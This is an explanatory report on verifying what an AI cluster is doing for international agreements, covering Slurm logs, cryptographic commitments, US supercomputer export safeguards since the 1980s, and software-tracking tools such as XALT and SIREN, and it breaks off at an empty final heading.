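# Job scheduler logs, software stacks and code declarations as evidence of what an AI cluster is doing

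## What a cluster's software records, and who writes the records

An AI cluster is a large set of specialised chips, linked by a fast network, that a company or government uses to develop and run AI models. The chips do two main kinds of work. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model responds. Inference runs a model with fixed weights to produce outputs, and is called serving when those outputs go to users. The same chips can do both, and an inspector walking past the machines cannot see which they are doing.

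Some proposed rules on AI depend on telling training from inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would forbid large-scale training but let existing chips keep running permitted inference. If no method gives enough assurance about some of the hardware, the draft would require its owner to switch it off. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the same arrangement and gives inference on existing models as its example of a permitted activity. Outside treaty drafting, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the two countries could cooperate on checking each other's AI safety commitments.

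Suppose the operator, the party that runs a cluster, claims that "this cluster only serves models". The verifier is the party that checks this claim without trusting the operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, calls the operator the "Prover", a term from computer security. The operator backs the claim with a declaration, its own statement of what ran, with which code, on which chips and for how long.

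Almost every layer of a cluster's software keeps records. These are the obvious evidence for a declaration, but their reliability depends on who controls that software. In the experiment reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the operator controls everything that runs on the chip, and the verifier controls one electrical probe.

### One training job and one serving deployment

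Suppose an engineer wants to train a language model on 512 chips. She writes a short script that names the program and the machines it needs, and submits it to a job scheduler, the software that queues computing jobs and assigns them to machines. Slurm, an open-source scheduler that many supercomputing centres use, gives the job a number and starts it once 64 machines with eight chips each are free. Each machine opens a container, a package that holds the program and the exact libraries it needs. Inside the container, the program calls an AI framework such as PyTorch. The framework turns operations on the model into kernels, small programs that run on the chips, each of which does something like one matrix multiplication.

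In every training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how far its predictions missed. They then work backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, and exchange these results, called gradients, across the cluster. A piece of code called the optimizer then updates the weights. Every so often, the program writes a checkpoint to storage with the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data, so that a crash does not lose weeks of work.

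A colleague now puts the finished model into service. He will probably use an orchestrator such as Kubernetes, which keeps a set number of copies of a service running rather than running a job to completion. A very long Slurm job would also work. His container holds a serving program, which reads the weights from storage once and then waits for requests. For each request, the chips first read the prompt (prefill) and then generate the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time (decode). Serving uses no backward pass or optimizer and doesn't change the weights in storage.

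The optimizer step most cleanly separates training from other work. Kimpson counts a five-second stretch of measurement as training if and only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, regardless of what the engineer called the job.

| Layer | Record from the training job | Record from the serving deployment | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler or orchestrator | User, machines, start, end, exit status | Number of copies, start times, restarts | The operator's administrators |
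| Container | Identifier of a package with training libraries | Identifier of a package with a serving program | The operator, who builds and stores the packages |
| Framework and program | Step count, error per step, settings | Requests, tokens, response times | The engineers who wrote or configured the program |
| Kernels on the chips | Profiler trace with backward pass, gradient exchange and optimizer | Profiler trace with prefill and decode | The operator, who decides whether a profiler runs at all |
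| Storage | Large checkpoints at intervals | One read of the weights, then mostly logs | The operator's administrators |
| Firmware | Version of the chip's low-level code | The same | Usually the hardware vendor, who approves each version |

Only the bottom row, firmware, is partly outside the operator's control. Baker and colleagues describe secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, and note that the hardware vendor typically gives the approval. But the firmware is the same whether the chip trains models or serves them, so a verifier can learn little about the workload from an ordinary firmware record. The verifier may also distrust the vendor, as is likely between the United States and China.

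A cluster's operator can easily turn off or alter its own Slurm records. According to *Accounting and Resource Limits*, part of the documentation from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, an administrator can configure the scheduler to collect accounting data on every job and job step, in a plain text file or a database. An administrator can also leave this off. Niflheim's *Slurm database*, a setup guide from one computing cluster, places the database in MySQL or MariaDB on the cluster's database node, which may be the same machine that runs the scheduler. These are ordinary databases, so anyone with the right password can edit a row.

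An operator can delete old job records using settings that SchedMD documents, and by default Slurm does not archive the jobs it purges. If a month of records is missing, a verifier who arrives later cannot tell from the database alone whether the cause was fraud or routine housekeeping. The agreement should therefore require archiving from the first day, with regular copies sent to someone other than the operator.

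Slurm's usual fields don't include the workload type. The log gives a job's name, but the user supplies it. Baker and colleagues sketch a design that would record the workload type. Whoever loads a job onto the cluster would have to state, in a fixed format, whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will sit. Trusted system software would then check the statement against the code and data as the job runs. Baker and colleagues present this as an outline for chips with much better security than today's, and the checking step remains an open research problem.

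### How much weight a record can bear

Any of these records should first be judged by how hard it would be to falsify. Renaming a job is easy, but inventing a scheduler entry, a profiler trace and a month of checkpoints that all agree is much harder, because each new record must match the others. Records with a second copy elsewhere are even harder to change undetected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists cloud providers' metadata and billing records among the existing sources for monitoring. Customers hold copies of their bills too, although this doesn't help when the operator is its own customer. Baker and colleagues observe that forging financial documents is harder where whistleblower programmes exist. The same presumably applies to job logs, since an administrator would have to do the editing and could report it.

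*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, distinguishes monitoring, which informs a regulator of what happened, from verification, which establishes that the monitoring report is true. A log from the operator's own database, with no other evidence to confirm it, is monitoring but not verification.

The records also differ in how much proprietary detail the operator gives away by handing them over. A job log reveals the size and length of a training run, which competitors would like to know but could not build a model from. A profiler trace can reveal a good deal about a model's design, and the training code and checkpoints are more or less the product itself. Baker and colleagues consider it fairly harmless for a company to declare which clusters it owns, but say that a declaration of how it uses them would contain its core intellectual property. Harack, Trager and colleagues,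 in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements.

The usual way to reduce the tradeoff is to run the check on a machine that both sides trust and let only a short result out. The two sides have to negotiate how short. A yes or no is one bit and model weights take up terabytes, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or a small amount of data.

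The last check on a record is whether it agrees with physical measurements. Chips draw current and give off heat, and the operator's software cannot alter the readings of a meter that the verifier owns. If the log shows a machine idle all night and the meter shows it under full load, the log is wrong or incomplete. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, so a verifier also needs the records to interpret the readings. Records differ in what they predict about those readings. A job log predicts when machines are busy, while a profiler trace predicts how the work varies from second to second, which gives the verifier far more to check against the meter.

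### Accurate records and complete records

Baker and colleagues organise the whole problem around a pair of demands they take from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that a state's nuclear declarations are correct and also that they are complete. For AI they divide each demand in two, which gives four subgoals:

- **1.A:** the declared uses of the chips are accurate, meaning that the operator did the work it claims to have done.
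- **1.B:** the declared uses, taken as accurate, have the properties the rules require.
- **2.A:** the declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.
- **2.B:** no large undeclared clusters exist.

For the claim "this cluster only serves models", 1.A is whether the listed jobs really were inference, and 2.A is whether any jobs are missing from the list. Software records can help answer both, though for different reasons and to different degrees. They are little help with 2.B, because logs on one cluster won't reveal another cluster in a different building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges the same limit for its own method, which works only on monitored chips.

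For subgoal 1.B, the claim itself may be the wrong one to check. Baker and colleagues consider a bare label of "training" or "inference" too coarse to complete any of the four subgoals in full, partly because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and writing that text is inference. A cluster truthfully labeled "inference" could still be producing training data for a model elsewhere. Whether that counts as a violation depends on how the parties worded the rule.

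The subgoals are useful because a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest one. An operator who wants to cheat needs to defeat only one subgoal and will pick the one where detection is least likely. Excellent checks on the accuracy of declared jobs therefore achieve very little if nobody is looking for undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues add that an operator might instead spread violations over several subgoals, each too small to notice. Later work has taken up the scheme. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes monitoring traffic between a data centre and the outside world, states its aim as 1.A and 2.A and does not address 1.B. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) makes a similar distinction based on timing, with audits of declared training runs catching false declarations after the fact and checks on chip activity catching prohibited work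 as it runs.

A scheduler log can be accurate without being complete. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours over a 30-day month (a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour). The log lists 40 serving jobs that total 540,000 chip-hours. The verifier picks ten of them, re-runs a sample of their requests on trusted machines (a check known as replay), and gets the recorded answers every time. Even if the records of the other thirty jobs are just as accurate, the log does not account for the remaining 180,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 250 chips working all month.

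Those chips may have been idle or under repair, or someone may have logged in to the machines directly and trained a model on them. Slurm's log would not show that training, because the accounting covers "jobs invoked with Slurm", according to ManKier's *sacct*, a manual page for the command that displays the log. The claim may therefore be false even though every line in the log is true.

Gaps can also arise without cheating. Kimpson's method compares a chip's electrical current with reference recordings of the work the operator has declared. In one of his examples, the operator declares decode, prefill and idle, but the inspectors record only decode. The reference is then incomplete even though, as he writes, "Nobody cheats".

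Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the general remedy compute accounting. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms that the registry is correct, and the data centre then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They describe that last step as a non-trivial argument. In the example above, the argument would fail unless the operator could account for the missing quarter or the rules allowed a training run of that size.

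### What a hash proves

Since the operator can edit almost every record, a verifier will want to hold the operator to the records as they stand at some moment, ideally without reading all of them. Cryptographic hashes make this possible. A hash function computes a short string from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 256 bits, whether the file is a single word or a year of logs. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

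An operator can use this property to commit to a log before anyone asks to see it. On the first of the month, the operator computes the hash of last month's log and gives the verifier only the hash, keeping the log itself. If the verifier later asks for the log, the operator produces it, and the verifier computes the hash again and checks whether the two match. A purge of the database no longer looks innocent, because the operator has committed to a file that it now cannot produce.

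One detail matters for secrecy. If the record is short and predictable, a plain hash does not hide it. A verifier who receives the hash of a one-word record can hash "training" and "inference" and see which one matches. The operator therefore puts a long random string *r* in front of the record *m* and hands over

*c* = H(*r* followed by *m*),

where H is the hash function. Without *r* the verifier cannot test guesses. When the time comes to open the commitment, the operator reveals *r* and *m* together.

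A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the log since the operator committed to it, but not that the log was accurate. Suppose an engineer trains a model overnight under the job name "chat-serving", and the operator commits to the log at eight the next morning. The hash will still match ten years later, although the job name is false. The operator could also have written anything else in the log, or left a job out, before eight. Firmware checks have the same limit. In remote attestation, a chip signs hashes of the software it has loaded and the verifier compares them with reference values, so the result is only as reliable as the chip and those values.

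Commitments give the verifier control over the order of events. The operator has to settle on its account before it knows which jobs the verifier will re-run or what the verifier's meter showed, and it cannot adjust the account afterwards to fit. If it commits daily rather than annually, it has a day instead of a year to work out a consistent false story. A commitment proves that a record existed by a certain time. To prove that results were not produced before a certain time, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply a fresh random value, which the operator must feed into the computation. The results then depend on that value, so the operator cannot have produced them before it arrived.

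## Usage logs as a condition of supercomputer exports

Decades before anyone proposed inspecting AI clusters, the United States required some foreign buyers of its supercomputers to keep usage logs and let American officials inspect them. The buyers said they wanted the machines for peaceful work such as weather forecasting, and the US government used the logs to look for evidence that the machines were not also being used to design weapons.

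The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a bundle of declassified papers from a committee of US agencies, explains that officials worried about supercomputer exports because a machine that forecasts rain can also help to design nuclear weapons. The United States already refused to sell supercomputers to the countries on the list of CoCom, the body through which Western allies coordinated controls on exports to communist states. It had also agreed with Japan, the only other manufacturer, that buyers elsewhere must keep those countries' nationals off the machines. Officials broadly agreed that scientists from the listed countries would be unlikely to do military work on a supercomputer if they had reason to believe it was being monitored. On this argument, the expectation of monitoring can deter misuse even if the monitor can't recognise every weapons calculation.

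### The Cray in New Delhi

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. India was a harder case than a Western ally because the Soviet Union was its main arms supplier and it had already exploded a nuclear device. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that officials in Washington feared the technology would reach Moscow or that India would use the machine for defence work, possibly against Pakistan. After a year of deadlock, the two governments had just reached a tentative agreement on safeguards. Its terms were secret, but observers widely believed that the United States had dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be free to make surprise inspections, which India had objected to as infringements of its sovereignty.

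The governments signed in October 1987. India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, priced at $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In November 1987, a minister told the Indian parliament that the two models used identical processors and differed only in capacity (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). Selling the smaller model was itself a safeguard that needed no inspector, because it limited what India could compute whatever program it ran.

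The Cray went to India's national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, report that it stayed under direct US security until 1994, and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. Dasgupta, a former official of India's space agency, recalls in Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing* that a US-appointed gatekeeper kept a strict watch on who came in and what the computer was processing. The space agency needed a faster computer for its radar images at the time, but the gatekeeper's presence effectively ruled out using the Cray.

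The verifier therefore had its own person on site, which is much stronger evidence than a log that the operator writes. There is one reported instance of the safeguards at work. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites Indian press reports from the previous May that scientists who wanted the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles had to leave without using it. Cray's officials offered this as proof that the safeguards worked. It shows that someone enforced the rule against an open request, but it is no evidence about the harder case, in which an engineer quietly passes the calculation to a colleague at the weather centre who already has an account.

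### The model safeguard plan

Such conditions became standard for sensitive buyers. In June 1991, the United States and Japan announced a common set for supercomputer exports to countries of security or proliferation concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* lists constant monitoring by security personnel, inspection of programs, audits of the computer's activity, and limits on who could use it and for what.

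The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses such exports, later published a model safeguard plan for buyers to sign. The version in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, which dates from after an April 2006 rule change, first lists banned uses, chiefly work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to deliver them. It then sets out how the buyer must run the machine.

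The computer's software must admit only authorised people, detect access attempts by anyone else, limit usage, generate logs and protect the accounting system that produces them. Security personnel arrange round-the-clock monitoring of the computer's security and decide whether each user is acceptable for the authorised work. They inspect programs "as necessary" for compliance with the licence and remove any that do not comply. They also inspect the usage logs as needed for the same purpose and keep them for at least two years. US officials may visit at short notice to analyse the programs, inspect current and archived logs, and check the users.

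The plan defines "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program. Someone who enters a bank transaction into an approved program does not have it. Under a similar rule in an AI agreement, a customer who sends prompts to an approved serving program would not have computational access, while an engineer who can load a new program on the cluster would have it and could start a training run. The rule would have to account for AI services that let customers train a model by submitting data to an approved program.

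BIS asked most commercial buyers only for a signed certification, and kept the right to add conditions in riskier cases. Even the full plan does not require the security personnel to come from the United States. They would presumably be the buyer's own staff, which would leave the operator in charge of the records.

### What the logs could prove

A usage log can show which account ran which program, and for how long. This is weak evidence of purpose, for the same reason a job name is weak evidence in an AI cluster's scheduler. The plan strengthens the evidence by combining the log with program inspection and a list of approved users. Inspection gives some grounds for believing that a program does what its name suggests, and the list excludes people with no legitimate reason to use the machine. A cheat would then need both an approved user and a program that passes inspection to hide a weapons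 calculation.

A determined buyer could probably both disguise a prohibited job and keep jobs out of the log. Many scientific programs are general, and one that simulates airflow will accept the shape of a civil aircraft or a missile. The log entry would look the same, so an inspector would also have to examine the input data. The log could also be incomplete. The buyer's administrators run the accounting software and hold the only copy of the log that the model plan requires, which they may lawfully destroy after two years. The plan provides for no physical measurement of the computer's activity, such as its electricity use, that an inspector could check the log against. An agreement written today could at least add a daily hash of the log.

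Reviewers at the time doubted that anyone could make practical use of the logs. *Export Controls* (1998), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports that officials at the Energy Department's laboratories thought it was easy to conceal how a computer is being used. They believed that the officials who visited exported machines could not tell, partly because the visitors had no computer-specific training. GAO accepted that a reviewer could determine how a computer was used by examining its internal data, but considered this costly, intrusive and a job for experts.

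Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did so, had made no short-notice visits, and did no remote monitoring. They regarded the safeguard plans as ultimately the exporter's responsibility, but an exporter that wants to keep a customer has little reason to look hard for violations. The lack of government checks also weakens the deterrence argument of 1985, which depended on users expecting someone to check, because any buyer could learn from GAO's report that Commerce was not doing so.

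### What site visits established

The government made on-site visits, which it called post-shipment verifications. A law of November 1997 required one for every computer above a set speed that went to a country of military or proliferation concern. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) describes the procedure. Teams, typically of two agents, spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. Under their guidelines, they had to record the serial number, look for upgrades, find out who had remote access and why, and judge whether the use fitted the stated purpose. The guidelines listed security that seemed too strict for a commercial facility as one clue.

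In the first year, exporters shipped 390 such computers, and Commerce completed visits to 104 of them. It reported all 104 as favourable, meaning that somebody had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence or exemption. A further check, still incomplete, found that two machines might have gone to a military user. The visits could therefore reveal that a computer had gone to the wrong user, which is useful but much easier than detecting a forbidden calculation by an approved user.

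China received 191 of the 390 machines, and Commerce visited one of them. Until June 1998, China did not allow the visits, on grounds of sovereignty. An arrangement that month permitted them under conditions, but according to GAO, it did not cover another 82 machines shipped afterwards because they lacked a Chinese end-user certificate.

### A closed site and a higher threshold

The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes how Israel's Ministry of Defense sought a Cray for its intelligence services, to make and break codes. In October 1995, experts from five US agencies voted against the sale because the machine would go to a secret site where nobody could verify its use. A Cray official described the site as a "black hole". A verifier that wants operators to allow inspections should likewise count a lack of access against them.

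The result did not last. Officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and Israel's was to run at 2,625. Under a policy change in force from January 1996, computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer counted as supercomputers and needed no security plan. The government then approved the sale, although Americans still could not enter the site and officials had learned nothing new about how Israel would use the machine.

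The main argument for the higher threshold was that slower machines were already too widespread to control at an acceptable cost. A Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments had reached this conclusion, though GAO found no empirical evidence to support it. But the study also found that countries could do nuclear weapons work effectively with "computing power below the controllable level", according to a State Department memo quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers*.

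Export licences for these computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. The safeguard plan was a licence condition, so buyers who didn't need a licence didn't sign one. In the first 21 months, 77 high performance computers went to China without individual licences. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, and some judged badly or broke the law. GAO mentions, for example, 17 computers that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

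The thresholds kept rising. The 1991 arrangement with Japan treated anything above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. By January 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the control threshold for countries such as China, India and Russia was going up from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1991 figure. Any AI agreement that defines its scope by machine speed will face the same pressure to raise its threshold as ordinary hardware improves.

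### The rule in 2026

Exporters still need a safeguard plan to send the fastest computers to some countries. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, in the text current in August 2026, requires them to attach a plan signed by the end user when they apply for a licence to send a high performance computer to a country in "Computer Tier 3", a group of higher security concern. The same applies to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and to parts that would upgrade computers already in any of these places. The rule still refers exporters to a sample plan on BIS's website.

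After shipping to a Tier 3 country, the exporter must also file a report by the end of the following month. eCFR's *High performance computers*, the online text of that rule, requires the report to include the buyer's name and address, the serial numbers and the computer's performance, but not information about usage.

The supplement has newer, separate paragraphs on AI chips. Applicants must attach a purchase order and add up the processing performance of all the chips. These paragraphs cover how much hardware a buyer gets and do not require logs.

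### From one buyer to two rivals

The United States could put a gatekeeper in New Delhi because India wanted a machine it could not yet make. Even then, the United States reportedly dropped two of its demands after India objected. India's next purchase, a $10 million Cray for a research institute in Bangalore, collapsed in December 1992 after a two-year dispute over safeguards. By then, as Auerbach reports, Indian scientists had built the Param, a supercomputer that linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. The latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, though still far behind Cray's best. India could use it in its nuclear programme without restriction. A Cray official conceded that the company's product was not superior enough to overcome India's anger at giving up control over its use.

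A seller's leverage also shrinks once the computer has arrived, as the Chinese refusals show. In a treaty between rivals that already own large clusters, there may be no sale to withhold. Each side would have to accept checks because the other side accepts them, which would change what each is willing to ask for. American officials faced a mild form of this problem with Japan, an ally, in 1985. Japan had agreed to restrict access to supercomputers, and according to the State Department papers, the United States needed an equivalent regime at home to keep the arrangement going. Some agencies hesitated once the rules were to cover American machines, and the National Science Foundation said that securing every remote terminal was impracticable.

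The record-keeping rules do not depend on leverage, so a treaty could copy the combined records of users, programs and usage, the archive that inspectors can demand at short notice, and the ban on upgrading or linking machines without approval. The treaty would also need a longer retention period and someone with the skill and budget to read the logs.

The resident gatekeeper would be much harder to copy, because an AI developer could lose its most valuable designs if a foreigner watched its programs run, whereas a weather centre reveals little of value. Automatic tracking of programs, or inspection of source code under tight controls, might expose less. User approval would also be less effective than it was in New Delhi, where forecasters and missile engineers belonged to different institutions and a guard could tell them apart. At an AI company, the same engineers may train a model one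 week and serve it the next, with a legitimate account for both.

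## Software tracking at supercomputing centres

A verifier would learn more about a job on an AI cluster from knowing which program ran than from a list of approved users. Many supercomputing centres automatically record which programs run, for reasons unrelated to inspections.

A centre has to decide which software to install, support and retire. *Automatic Library Tracking Database at NERSC* describes the problem at a centre with more than 6,000 users. Staff could get some idea from logs of which applications people ran, but they had no good way to track libraries, the ready-made code that many applications share. In *Standing Together for Reproducibility in Large-Scale Computing*, James, Wilkins-Diehr and colleagues (2014) wanted centres to consider tracking software to help researchers repeat calculations. A researcher needs to know which compiler and library versions the original calculation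 used, and these can change from week to week on a shared machine.

Centres also track software to catch misuse. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) mentions several cases of people mining cryptocurrency on research machines. This motive is the closest to a treaty verifier's, because a miner has a reason to disguise the job.

### Recording at the linker and at launch

A compiler translates source code, and a linker then joins the result to the libraries it needs to make a program. The Automatic Library Tracking Database (ALTD), which Mark Fahey and colleagues introduced in 2010, puts a small script in front of the linker. The script saves the linking command, which lists the libraries, and then calls the real linker. Another script, in front of the job launcher, records each run of the program. Staff can use both sets of records to work out how often people run programs built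 with a given library.

The design notes for XALT, ALTD's successor, describe a similar script at the linker. The script records the build and adds a watermark, an identifier inside the finished program that connects later runs to that build. When a program starts, XALT uses a standard Linux feature to load an extra library into it. Code in that library runs before and after the program's own code, so XALT can record the start and end of each run without changing the program. The feature does not work on static programs, which have all their libraries copied into them in advance. XALT can track those only if they were built with this script at the linker.

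A run record includes the user, the project account, the job number and the program's location on disk. According to Jakobsche and colleagues, XALT also collects the libraries, the modules (software packages the centre installs for users to load), the environment variables (settings a program inherits when it starts) and a hash of the executable (the program file). Slides from EasyBuild (2017) describe hashing the shared libraries as the slowest step, taking about one second the first time and 0.04 seconds after that. This delay would not be an obstacle on an AI cluster, where a job may run for days. Both hashes use SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. This weakness hardly matters for counting library versions, but a verifier would want SHA-256.

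Python, the language of most AI work, needs separate treatment because the machine launches the Python interpreter, which then reads the user's script. NCSA, the Illinois supercomputing centre, has a version of XALT for its Delta machine that writes a record for every package a script imports. Activating a software environment produces about 300 of these records and starting a Jupyter notebook about 800, which helps to explain why XALT lets each site filter what it keeps.

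### One record from an AI job

Suppose XALT had been running when the engineer trained her model on 512 chips and her colleague put it into service. Both programs are Python scripts. The records might look like this:

| Field | Training job | Serving program | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and account | The engineer, language-model project | Her colleague, same project | Who ran it |
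| Path and hash of the executable | Python interpreter | The same interpreter, same hash | That the program is in Python |
| Libraries present at launch | Standard system libraries | The same | Very little, since Python loads most libraries later |
| Imported packages | PyTorch, a data-loading package | PyTorch, a web-server package | That an AI framework was present, with a hint of its use |
| Modules and environment variables | Chip vendor's software, 512 processes | Chip vendor's software, 8 processes | That the job probably used AI chips, and how many |
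| Start and end | 11 days apart | Start only, because an administrator stopped it | Duration, if the program exited normally |
| Job number | Matches the scheduler's log | Matches the scheduler's log | Where to look for more |

The package list is the best evidence that a program uses an AI framework, but it cannot reliably distinguish training from inference. PyTorch contains the code for both, and importing it loads the optimizer code even if the program never takes an optimizer step. XALT can record which functions an executable contains but, according to its design notes, not whether the program calls them. A web-server package suggests serving, though a training program can import one too. A run of 512 processes over 11 days suggests training, but a large service can run for months.

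The package records are also easy to lose. On Delta, XALT keeps them in temporary memory and moves them to permanent storage when the program exits normally. A serving program typically runs until someone stops it, and a long training job may crash or reach its time limit, so the most informative records of AI jobs may never reach the database. NCSA suggested a clean-up script that could save them, but had not yet verified it.

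Another gap in standard XALT is that it writes start records only for larger jobs that use MPI, the usual communication standard in scientific computing. Any other program leaves no run record if it ends abnormally, and many AI programs don't use MPI. NCSA's version can write a start record for every process, which a verifier would want as a minimum.

### Coverage on Blue Waters

*Final Report Workload Analysis of Blue Waters (ACI 1650758)*, by Jones, White and colleagues (2017), reports how complete this tracking was on Blue Waters, a Cray supercomputer at the University of Illinois with about 27,000 machines, or nodes. The study covered more than 4.5 million jobs from April 2013 to September 2016. In 2014 and 2015, ALTD had complete data for 51% of node-hours (a node-hour is one node in use for one hour) and partial data for another 31%. It had complete data for only 25% of jobs, so jobs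 that used more node-hours were more likely to have a full record.

One reason for the gaps was that ALTD followed only jobs started through aprun, Cray's launcher. Another was that it cut off each linking command at 4 kilobytes to save database space. Large applications have long linking commands with the libraries at the end, so the cut often removed the part staff wanted.

NAMD, a molecular simulation program, was the most heavily used application on the machine, and it relies on fast Fourier transforms, a common mathematical operation. Only 0.004% of NAMD jobs had a complete command showing a Fourier transform library, while 85% had a shortened command that showed none. Someone who took the database at face value would have concluded that NAMD hardly ever used these libraries. A verifier who searched similar records for training software and found none could make the same mistake.

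XALT covered only 4% of node-hours from its introduction in November 2015. ALTD's coverage was also small in 2016, so Jones and colleagues left that year out of their library analysis. Several features of XALT's design can lower coverage, including the site's filters and the need to have tracking switched on. Default settings also seem to matter. Darshan, a tool on the same machine that records how programs read and write files, collected little data before January 2015, probably because it was optional. Its coverage rose after it became the default that month, but only to 26% of node-hours.

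The launcher's own logs did far better, covering 95% of jobs and 99% of node-hours. They usually recorded the program's path and the number of nodes. They did not list libraries, but the path was enough for Jones and colleagues to name the program behind more than 90% of usage. Some names were uninformative, such as "python" or a wrapper that starts other programs and hides what they are. Another name in the data was "caffe", an early AI framework that can train and run models.

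Even at 99%, the unexplained computing came to about 4.6 million node-hours, equivalent to 150 nodes running for the whole three and a half years. Some launch records had timestamps up to 30 days before or 70 days after the job they belonged to. These look like ordinary errors at a centre with nothing to hide. A verifier would need to know a cluster's normal error rate before treating a discrepancy as a sign of cheating, and would have to keep that rate low enough that the unexplained node-hours could not accommodate a prohibited training run.

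### Putting a name to a program

Jones and colleagues drew on XDMoD, open-source software that combines job records from many sources and lets staff chart them. Its developers first built it as an independent audit tool for a national programme of shared supercomputers, according to *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018). To identify an application, XDMoD takes the program's path from XALT or a similar tool. If no path is recorded, it checks the processes on the machines, ignoring housekeeping commands such as copying files. It then compares the result with patterns for 188 known applications.

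Jobs that match no pattern go into an "uncategorized" group. An earlier machine-learning study of this group found that 80–90% of the jobs were users' own code, and the rest were known applications that the patterns had missed. On an AI developer's cluster, almost every important program would presumably be the developer's own code. A public list would identify little of it, so the operator would have to include reference copies of its programs in the declaration.

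### Recognising a renamed program

A path is also easy to change. SIREN, the tool that Jakobsche and colleagues built, tries to recognise a program from its contents instead. An ordinary hash is of limited use for this because recompiling a program with one small change gives a completely different value. SIREN therefore adds fuzzy hashes, which are similar when two files are similar. The method cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on its content, hashes each piece and joins the results into one string. Comparing two strings gives a score from 0 (no similarity) to 100 (effectively identical files).

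SIREN takes fuzzy hashes of the whole program file, the readable text inside it, and the names of its functions and global variables. It also takes fuzzy hashes of the lists of modules, compilers and libraries. If an unlabelled program's six hashes are very similar to those of a known program, the two probably belong to the same software.

The first test took place on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with about 12,000 AMD chips. Twelve volunteers loaded SIREN in their jobs between December 2024 and March 2025, and it recorded data on 13,448 jobs and 2.3 million processes. Most of this activity was housekeeping. One volunteer submitted 11,782 of the jobs and used only system commands, largely to create and delete files and directories. The volunteers' own programs accounted for 9,042 of the processes.

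File and path names were enough to label all of these programs except one, which appeared in three jobs under uninformative names. SIREN's closest match for it, with a score of 100 on all six measures, was a copy of ICON, a climate and weather simulation program. The other matches that Jakobsche and colleagues list were also versions of ICON. Six of them scored 0 on the file as a whole but 82 on function names, so comparing whole files alone would have missed them. The libraries were further evidence of a climate program, as they included some for common climate data formats and one from a European climate project.

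This is a good result, but a single case gives no error rate. The best match was effectively an identical file under another name, which an ordinary hash could have found, and nobody had tried to disguise the program. A verifier can reasonably use a high score to show that two programs are related, but should not clear an operator because of a low score, since an operator with a reason to hide a program could change it far more than recompiling does.

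For Python, SIREN identifies imported packages from the files the interpreter has loaded into memory. It also takes a fuzzy hash of the script. If an operator had declared its training script, a verifier could recognise the same script even if it had been renamed as a chat server. This would not work if the script could either train or serve depending on settings stored elsewhere, because the hash doesn't cover those settings.

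The version of SIREN on LUMI collected nothing from static programs or from programs inside containers. That would be a serious gap on an AI cluster, where jobs commonly run in containers. SIREN would have missed the engineer's training program, for example, because it runs in one. The container problem looks solvable, since Jakobsche and colleagues plan to extend the tool and NCSA already configures XALT to collect data inside containers on Delta.

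### Tools for users with nothing to hide

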